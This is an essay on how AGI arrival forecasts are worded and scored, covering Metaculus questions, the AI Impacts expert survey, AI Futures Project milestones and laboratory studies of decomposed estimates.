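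The Loebner Prize is no longer run. Its organisers last held the contest in 2019 and never awarded the silver medal. Metaculus asked forecasters about the medal in *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Five people answered, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous". Aguirre's question avoided this because the words "of the type" allow a comparable test in place of the contest. Somebody still has to organise such a test, and Metaculus then has to decide whether it was comparable.

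Even a well-run test of this sort measures something odd, which is whether a capable system can hide what it knows. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* gives the example of a judge who asks for the population of Norway. An exact answer would reveal the machine, because most people would say they had no idea. Developers could probably teach a system to hide its knowledge with some extra training or even a good prompt, but a model without either would fail.

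The game looks like the most arbitrary criterion, but it may now also be the easiest to meet. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model that works out new games this quickly could probably explore 24 rooms in 100 hours. But a laboratory has little reason to spend researchers' time on a formal demonstration with a game from 1984, so the median forecast partly reflects whether anyone will run one.

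### Four harder tests for a general system

Barnett's version asks only that some humans can do each thing. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio, and in which the judges have instructions to ask hard questions that favour the human
- put together a 1:8 scale model kit of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, using suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people
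- average at least 90% across all the subjects in a large question-and-answer test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, counting one answer per problem and not the best of several

The unified clause applies here too. One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the model Ferrari, and Metaculus staff decide whether the Turing test was well designed. The models of late 2026 should soon pass the exam questions and interview problems. The model Ferrari might take longer, because a language model can't assemble it without a robot, and few developers are good at both language models and robotics.

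An earlier wording also required at least 75% in every subject of the Hendrycks test, but that condition had been removed by March 2026. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to open questions and says it typically records them in the question's text, but a forecaster who doesn't reread the question after a change is still answering the old version.

Barnett's question resolves in one of three ways, whichever comes first: a developer demonstrates a system that meets every criterion, a developer states confidently and credibly that an existing system would meet them, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts he picks in good faith decides by majority vote. The question resolves to the date on which the developer first described the system publicly, even if the judgement comes later. For example, a committee could decide in 2028 that a model announced in 2026 had met the criteria, and the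 question would resolve to 2026, so the event may already have happened while the question is still open.

### What one system having to pass everything does to the date

Call the date on which some system first passes test 1 *T₁*, and so on up to *T₄*. The date *T* on which a single system passes all four can't be earlier than the latest of these:

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

The corresponding rule for probabilities is that the chance of all four tests being passed by a given date can't be higher than the chance for the least likely one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each test has an 80% chance of being passed by the end of 2028. The joint chance could be as high as 80%, if either all four are passed by then or none are, or as low as 20%, if at most one is missed. If the tests were independent, it would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Suppose instead that three of the tests are almost certain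 to be passed by then and the model car test has a 30% chance. The forecast for "general AI" is then 30% at most, and it depends almost entirely on progress in robotics.

The unified clause pushes the date later still, since four systems that each pass one test don't count. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that Aguirre's question was settled in spirit in 2020, when GPT-3 showed surprising range with language and DeepMind's Agent57 did the same with Atari games. But neither system could do both, and the essay says the question stayed open because of the unified clause and the game requirement.

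Aguirre and Barnett turned "general AI" into specific tests, as Metaculus advises for vague questions, but then combined them into one question with one date. Separate questions would have shown which test the crowd thought was hardest and how that changed. Aguirre had asked about the game alone in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), which closed to forecasts in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019.

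### Where the two forecasts stand

Neither question had resolved when last seen. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open between 10 November and early December 2026, with a median of 15 April 2030. The latest listing for the weakly general AI question dates from between July and October 2026 and gives a median of 3 September 2027. The brackets in the table below hold the middle half of the crowd's probability.

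| Date of the listing | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (Sept 2025 – Oct 2029) | |
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 Aug 2027 (Mar 2026 – Mar 2031) | Oct 2033 |
| End of October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – June 2045) |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – June 2041) |
| July to October 2026 | 3 Sept 2027 (Sept 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |
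| 10 November to early December 2026 | | 15 Apr 2030 |

The median date for weakly general AI was December 2026 in the January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and June 2028 in the June 2026 Metaculus listing. It slipped by 18 months in 17 months, even though models were improving quickly. Each month without a demonstration was evidence that nobody was in a hurry to give one, and a forecaster who thinks "a year or two from now" has to keep moving the date, so the slip probably doesn't mean that forecasters were becoming gloomier about AI. By the next listing, the median had moved more than nine months earlier. The median for general AI moved much further, from February 2033 to April 2030 in about half a year.

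The listing from the second half of 2026 also includes a forecast that the first superintelligent AI will follow weakly general AI by 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the same listing's date for general AI. Taken at face value, these forecasts put superintelligence before general intelligence. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so it's possible that no forecaster expected that order. The order would baffle a reader who went by the titles, but it makes more sense given the criteria, which require general AI to build a model car. The next section covers a similar problem with wording in surveys.

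### The platform's rules, and how far the two questions follow them

Metaculus has condensed its advice to question writers into two documents. In its guidelines, besides the points about definitions and sources in the first section, it asks writers to think through borderline cases and leave as little room for discretion as they can, so that people don't argue later about who was right. The title must not mislead readers about how the question might resolve, and details that would clutter it can go into fine print. Under the *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators also check that the title makes no stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. Writers should remove any complicating detail that doesn't make the question more insightful.

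The two AGI questions would struggle to meet Metaculus's current rules for question writers. Their titles refer to "general" AI, but the criteria are narrower in some ways (nothing about holding down a job or learning a new profession) and broader in others (assembling a model car). Barnett's committee gives a vote to the question's author, while Metaculus now lets only its own staff resolve questions and tells writers never to give an author that power. Judging a two-hour Turing test would also take longer than the usual limit of 15 minutes of staff time, though Metaculus makes exceptions for important questions. The questions may well be older than the rules, and Metaculus has reason to keep them, since a series that goes back to 2020 is hard to replace.

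Metaculus closes a question without an outcome when the question's criteria can't be applied. It uses "Ambiguous" when the facts stay unclear and "Annulled" when the question itself is flawed. Nobody gets a score in either case, so the forecasts can't show who was right. Some questions written by language models are also annulled, and a later section gives the rates.

### Four ways for an AI question to fail

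A question is ambiguous when its wording has two reasonable readings that give different answers. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write, argued over an ambiguity in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market grew out of a disagreement between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its criteria had clauses about what must happen "before the IMO", the annual competition. One trader thought it fair to run a new model on the latest contest's problems, provided it hadn't seen them, since a gold-medal score would prove that the ability existed. The same trader conceded that, on a strict reading of the clauses, the market should stay open. Both readings have some merit, because people wanted to know about the capability but had written criteria that depended on the date.

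A question is underspecified when it leaves out something the answer depends on. An example would be "Will any model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark with two harnesses, which are the software that runs a model and manages its memory between steps. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The answer would therefore depend on which harness counts, a detail few people would think to include in the question.

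A question resolves spuriously when a system meets its criteria but the event people cared about hasn't happened. A developer could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The system would count as unified because a single set of weights would handle all of these tasks, and it could talk about each of them. It might be no more general than before, and possibly worse at everything else. Several other Metaculus forecasts cover periods that begin when AGI arrives, including one on economic growth five years afterwards (7.41% a year) and one on human extinction within five years (1%). If they use the same criteria, a spurious resolution would start all of those periods. Moderators check for this kind of dependence between questions, partly because it hides terms that forecasters should read.

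The last failure is a trivial route, an easy way to force an answer that the question's writer did not intend. In an adversarial Turing test, a judge can identify the machine, however intelligent it is, by asking for something that commercial chatbots refuse to do. A model could fail this way for years and then pass when its developer temporarily turned off the refusals. Barnett's second route may have the same flaw, since it allows a press statement to replace a test. The words "confident" and "credible" are meant to prevent this, but somebody has to judge credibility.

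These problems get worse when people read only a question's title. In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast was a 61.6% chance that an "AI created song" would chart on the Billboard Hot 100 before 2027. One person in a forecasting contest, who had seen only the title, said that his estimate would run from 5% to 80% depending on the criteria, which were one click away. The title didn't make clear, for example, whether a human singing AI-written lyrics would count, or a song that a person had assembled from AI-generated loops.

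### Declarations, panels and authors

Another way to settle whether AGI has arrived is to rely on a declaration by a prominent person or organization. Metaculus has asked when a sitting US president will make a declaration about AI that meets a stated criterion, and whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI. The second resolved as no. Declarations are public and have dates, so they suit a forecasting platform. But Metaculus advises against questions that depend on a person or body using particular words, unless the words are formal or well defined. Its example of a poor question is whether any part of the US federal government would conclude by a certain date that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Officials under pressure tend to choose soft wording, and then forecasters argue about whether it counts. A government that thought a company had built AGI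 might also say nothing for security reasons, or announce it early for political ones.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra showed how ambiguous such statements can be. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of the start of AGI in remarks accompanying the release, which Forlini (2026) covers in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. It is unclear whether he was claiming that OpenAI had built AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang's post would satisfy a question about whether the head of a major technology company will declare AGI, but not Barnett's question, which requires the developer to state that its system meets the listed criteria.

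A panel of experts can consider more than the literal wording of a question. In their October 2025 contract, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue depended on the verdict, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. That is a good reason to have someone else decide, but the result then depends heavily on who picks the panel and what definition it applies.

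Less formal panels have the same weakness. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve yes if "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. A trader who wanted to bet on the subject rejected that test, arguing that industry experts are biased, and asked for a definition.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, made a bet that combines a list of ten tasks with a panel of judges. The panel will decide whether AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Someone who cared only about the expected payout would have to be about 91% sure that AI will succeed to take Brundage's side.

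The "eight of ten" rule is an improvement on the Metaculus list because one unusually hard task can't block a positive result. If each task had an independent 80% chance of being achieved, the chance of achieving all ten would be 11%, but the chance of achieving at least eight would be 68%. Forrester, a research company, complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus shifted to them after helping to write a different definition. A written list is useful partly because it fixes the terms of a bet even if people later change their minds about what AGI is.

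The remaining option is to let the question's author decide, which Manifold permits and Metaculus doesn't. In Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the author promised that if no test had settled the matter by the end of 2025, the market would resolve to the author's "subjective credence" that existing systems could do it. One trader had bet against it despite thinking the feat was possible in principle, because it wasn't clear that anyone would do it in practice. The fallback deals with that problem, which also keeps the weakly general question open, but it means that traders are forecasting the author's opinion.

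### Rules and principles

Forecasters disagree about how to resolve a question when applying its criteria literally would defeat its purpose. Some favour rules and want the criteria applied as written, even when the result looks silly, because everyone could read them in advance and nobody can bend them afterwards. Others favour principles and want the resolver to consider what the question was for. Forecasting platforms differ on this too. *Long list of AI questions*, a set of questions recommended to the funder Open Philanthropy, describes Metaculus as wanting explicit and rigorous questions and Manifold as closer to "anything goes". It also says the boundary between questions fit for a tournament and questions that no reasonable effort could resolve is fairly arbitrary.

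Metaculus relies on judgement as well as rules. If a question names a source, staff assume that forecasters are predicting the true answer, not what the source publishes, unless the author has stressed otherwise. Barnett's criteria contain many phrases that the resolver has to interpret, such as "sufficiently similar" and "or the equivalent of". These phrases keep the question from failing just because a toy company has stopped making a kit, but they also mean that two honest people could disagree about whether a robot that assembled a bookcase had met the criteria.

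Rules seem better for scoring forecasters, where fairness between them matters most and good questions can outweigh a bad one. A policymaker who wants to know when AI will transform the economy gets little from a cleanly resolved question about Atari. A sensible compromise is to ask both kinds of question and keep them separate. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* does this for Barnett's question. It resolves when his does, and its author then says whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Traders give a 76% chance that the criteria will turn out too weak.

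That leaves a 24% chance that the author will consider whatever meets the criteria to be AGI. The median forecast in late 2026 was mid-April 2030, which implies a 50% chance that something will meet the criteria by then. If the author's verdict doesn't depend on the date, the chance of both happening by then is 0.5 × 0.24, or 12%. The 76% comes from a handful of people betting play money some time ago, so the 12% only roughly illustrates how much a headline forecast can differ from the probability of the event it seems to describe. It also leaves out systems that the author would call AGI but that haven't met the criteria because nobody has given them a robot arm and a model car to assemble.

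## The survey that asked when machines will do all human work

Metaculus defines general AI with lists of tests that somebody can run, while AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything people do for a living. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round of this survey. In October 2023, the team emailed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the people the emails reached, 2,778 replied, or 15%. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would exist.

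### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues wrote two versions of the question and assigned them to respondents at random. The tasks version, which 1,714 people answered, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupations version, which 774 people answered, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both versions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and left out work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

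Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The 2022 round had a similar gap, and so did the first round in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, which had 352 respondents.

| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
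|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation. The chance that all occupations are automatable by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance that all tasks are. The researchers as a group put it far lower, though no individual gave contradictory answers, because each person was asked only one version of the question.

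Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) allow a rough check. The median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks within 40 years, assuming no disruption, and a 10% chance that they could do all occupations within 50 years, without that assumption. If the instruction explained the whole gap, respondents would have to think a major disruption at least 80% likely. That is hard to believe, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

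Another possible cause is that the occupations group answered other questions first. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case will find it difficult to give an earlier date for all occupations together. Someone who reads "every task" without this preparation may picture a typical task and forget the hardest one. If so, the occupations group reasoned more carefully, but their dates were not necessarily better. The jobs they most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced very quickly.

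Respondents may also have misread the questions. Some may have thought of adoption despite the instruction, or assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks do not. The survey can't separate these explanations, because the disruption clause, the warm-up questions and the definitions all changed together. A future round could do so by giving both groups the same introduction and varying one thing at a time.

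Most readers hear only about the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only the tasks date, and one gave both. He recommends pooling the answers to both versions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also wants summaries to show how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

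The objection to pooling is that respondents seem to have understood the two versions as different events, so the pooled curve doesn't describe either. Adamczewski answers that scientists often combine things that are only partly alike, and that Grace and colleagues already pool the differing answers to two other wordings. He concedes that a purist could call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". His range is a fairer headline than 2047 alone, but a reader who cares about one of the definitions still needs the separate figures.

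### Asking for a year or for a probability

The other two wordings concern the form of the answer. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and supplied dates: in how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance? The other half saw fixed dates and supplied probabilities: how likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years? (The last date was 50 years for occupations. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would be comparable.) Adamczewski gives the median answers:

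| What respondents had to supply | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

People asked for a date said there was an even chance of machines doing all tasks within 20 years, while people asked for a probability put the chance within 20 years at 30%. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, and their published date of 2047 is a compromise between them.

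The 2016 round showed the same effect. Levermore (2023), who later scored that survey's shorter-term forecasts, quotes its authors as saying that people "consistently" give later forecasts when asked for probabilities. He found the effect less consistent for narrow tasks. In a sample of ten, asking for a probability gave a later forecast in five cases, the same forecast in three and an earlier one in two.

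Nobody has shown why the effect occurs, but the form of the question may push people in both directions. Someone who doubts that the machines will ever exist can write 20% for each of the three dates. If asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90%, the same person has to name a year or refuse. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Many others may have written a date they did not fully believe.

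### Converting between the two with a hazard rate

A person with consistent beliefs could answer in either form, because a date with a probability attached and a probability with a date attached are two ways of reading the same curve. The hazard rate is a useful way to check for consistency. It is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before then. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance that the event has still not happened after *t* years is (1 − h)ᵗ, so

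P(event within t years) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

With a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, rather than 100%, because each year's 10% applies only if the event hasn't already happened. The median is about 6.6 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9), when the chance reaches 50%. The chance reaches 10% after one year and 90% after almost 22. A forecaster who says both "10% a year" and "an even chance in 20 years" has made a mistake, because the second needs a hazard rate of only about 3.4%.

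Under a constant hazard rate, the median also stays the same distance away until the event happens. A forecaster whose median is 6.6 years away today will give 6.6 years again next January, so the forecast date moves a year later every year. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI behaved much like this from January 2025 to June 2026.

Hazard rates for the arrival of AI are unlikely to be constant. If they vary, the chance that the event hasn't happened after t years is the product of each year's chance of its not happening, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ). Converting the survey's median answers about tasks into hazard rates shows how the two wordings differ. The dates imply a rate of about 2% a year for the first five years, 4% a year until year 20, and 5% a year from then until year 50. The probabilities imply about 1% a year for the first decade, 2.5% a year for the second, and less than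 2% a year for the next two. These are medians of separate answers and describe no single respondent, but the difference is large. People who gave dates seem to think that the yearly chance grows as research continues, while people who gave probabilities seem to think that if the machines haven't arrived in 20 years, something is probably preventing it. Asking respondents directly whether they expect the yearly chance to rise or fall would test this.

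### From one date to a series of milestones

A date question can also be split by choosing events that must happen first and estimating the time between them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked this way since Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development. Readers often took 2027 as the group's prediction for when AGI would arrive. It was the single most likely year, but the group's medians were somewhat later because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates.

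The group's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (roughly, judgement about which experiments are worth running), and then improves itself in a feedback loop that the group calls an intelligence explosion. Its forecasts use three milestones:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
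- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers and no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The date of the last milestone is the date of the first plus the two gaps. Averages can be added like this, but medians generally can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two steps has a 10% chance of being completed each year once it starts, and the second can start only when the first is complete. Each step has a median of 6.6 years, and adding these gives 13.2 years. The median for both steps together is actually about 15.9 years, because one very slow step can delay the total by much more than a fast one can shorten it. Forecasters who add up their best guess for each step will therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

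The steps in the AI Futures Project's model aren't independent, though. Once AI speeds up research, it shortens every later gap, and evidence about one step changes the forecast for the others. The group's dates have moved substantially for this reason. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if there was no large deliberate slowdown in development. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

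Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. They then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. A straight-line projection of research taste gave July or September 2027. A projection of how much faster staff say they work with AI gave mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027.

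These methods agree fairly well, but several of them start from the same few observations of AI companies, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The full model had also failed badly just before. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The size of that surprise is a reason to think the new dates could easily be too early or too late.

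Splitting the date into milestones let forecasters correct the whole forecast with one measurement, which they could not do with the answer "2047", but it did not make the milestones easy to score. The Automated Coder milestone depends on whether a company would rather lay off its engineers than stop using AI. No company will ever face that choice, so the question would fail most tests of resolvability. Forecasters have to estimate the milestone from things they can measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they first used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They now prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder.

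The milestones are also narrower than the survey's events. A company could replace its researchers with AI while people still wired houses, so the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the survey's 2047 are forecasts of different events.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

Nobody can yet score the dates forecast for automating all tasks or all occupations, but both the survey and its rivals included smaller questions that have since closed. In early 2023, Levermore checked 32 narrow milestones from the 2016 survey, using the researchers' median dates. He judged that 10 had happened, while the researchers had expected about 9, and gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Moving every date 1.5 times further away, or 1.5 times closer, made the score worse.

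The score of 0.21 is less impressive than it looks, because giving each milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have earned the same score. The researchers were about right on how many milestones would be reached, but not much better than chance at predicting which ones. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. His scoring was rough because he rounded probabilities down and had to judge whether a task was "feasible" when laboratories don't always publish what they can do.

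He did not score the respondents who gave probabilities, because the earliest date they were asked about was ten years after the survey. That date came in 2026, so somebody could now compare the two wordings on the same 32 tasks. For a top-forty song, the respondents who gave dates put the chance at 50% within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 27.5%. If such a song was feasible by 2026, the two forecasts score 0.25 and 0.53. If it wasn't, they score 0.25 and 0.08.

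The survey's long-range forecasts have been much less accurate in mathematics. In 2016 researchers gave a median of 50 years until AI could routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) reports that a December 2024 survey put the date of such a solution at about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026.

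The Forecasting Research Institute has scored a different group, the 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) who took part in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

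The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks the same people for forecasts over three years, so a change in the results can't come from a change in who replied. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first results from 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The Navier–Stokes solution would settle that question as a yes, with a respectable Brier score of 0.16, though Todd notes that its formal validation could take several years. That score would hide a large error about timing. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is about 6% a year, so the experts would have thought a solution within a year very unlikely. Scoring the probability of an event by a distant date doesn't penalize forecasters for expecting it much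 too late.

Todd, who is on the panel, compared some of its other forecasts with events. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel made. It scored 94% by September. Most panellists expected METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In Todd's account, the experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters and the general public expected even slower progress. The exceptions were economic growth and employment, where most forecasters correctly expected little effect by now.

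The AI Futures Project made a smaller mistake in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to 75% in July. They could work this out because the scenario gave dated numbers for many intermediate quantities. If a survey asks only for the year of full automation, its answers can't be checked for decades.

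LEAP also had a problem with wording. To make a vague question about the pace of progress resolvable, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would choose something else. Readers pointed out the error, and the institute corrected both its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

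## Laboratory experiments on whether people estimate better in parts

The AI Futures Project's milestones made its forecasts easier to correct, but it is too early to say whether they made the forecasts more accurate. Psychologists have studied splitting since the 1970s, using questions whose answers they could look up. In the usual experiment, one group estimates a quantity directly, while another estimates several parts of it and the experimenter combines their answers. Splitting greatly improved the estimates for some questions and made them much worse for others.

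### Polaroid film, tobacco and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities: the number of American families, the number of high-school dropouts in a year, the packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used, the pounds of tobacco the country produced, and the postcards local pupils sent in for a chewing-gum contest. Half the students in each class answered directly, and the others answered a chain of smaller questions. For the film, these covered the population, average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the packs each owner used, and the share of the film that was colour. The people who wrote the chains didn't know the true answers.

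The researchers measured accuracy with an error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1. If the true answer is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5.

The students who split the questions did worse in only one of 13 comparisons, and significantly better in nine. Splitting helped most on the questions that people knew least about. In one group, the median error ratio for the number of families was 1.3 with either method, but splitting cut it from 5.4 to 2.3 for dropouts and from 831 to 148 for the postcards. Splitting also prevented many of the worst mistakes. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split ones.

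Armstrong and colleagues compared the methods by subtracting one error ratio from the other, which makes gains look very large on questions where estimates are far off. Dividing the ratios shows smaller gains. Splitting cut the postcard error by a factor of 5.6 in that group and 1.9 in another, and even the better of the two split results was wrong by a factor of 148. Splitting may also help less when people have to choose the parts themselves. In a small side test, eleven students who made up their own parts did worse on both of their questions than eleven who were given parts, though the difference could have been chance.

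MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) also found that splitting helped, in a similar study with questions such as the value of the cars Americans had imported the year before. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, sorted the 1988 questions by the size of the answer and by how much people disagreed about it. On six questions with large answers and a lot of disagreement, the typical error ratio was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for split ones. On five questions with smaller answers and little disagreement, splitting made the estimates slightly worse, with a typical error ratio of 1.8 for direct estimates and 2.3 for split ones.

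### Ten new problems

To test this pattern, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and gave them ten new problems. Four had answers of four digits or fewer, and six had answers of seven digits or more. The table shows the average error ratio for each method. All the quantities are for the United States except the wheat.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct | Split |
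|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the country in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
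| Car accidents in a year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat the world grows in a year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as about twentyfold, but they too subtracted the error ratios, and 19.78 is the median difference. Dividing the direct error by the split error instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold, ranging from fiftyfold for car accidents to almost none for shoes.

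Only five of the ten differences were large enough to rule out chance with any confidence. In those five, splitting helped with the questions about the area, the accidents, the wheat and the coin, and hurt with the one about Argentine immigrants.

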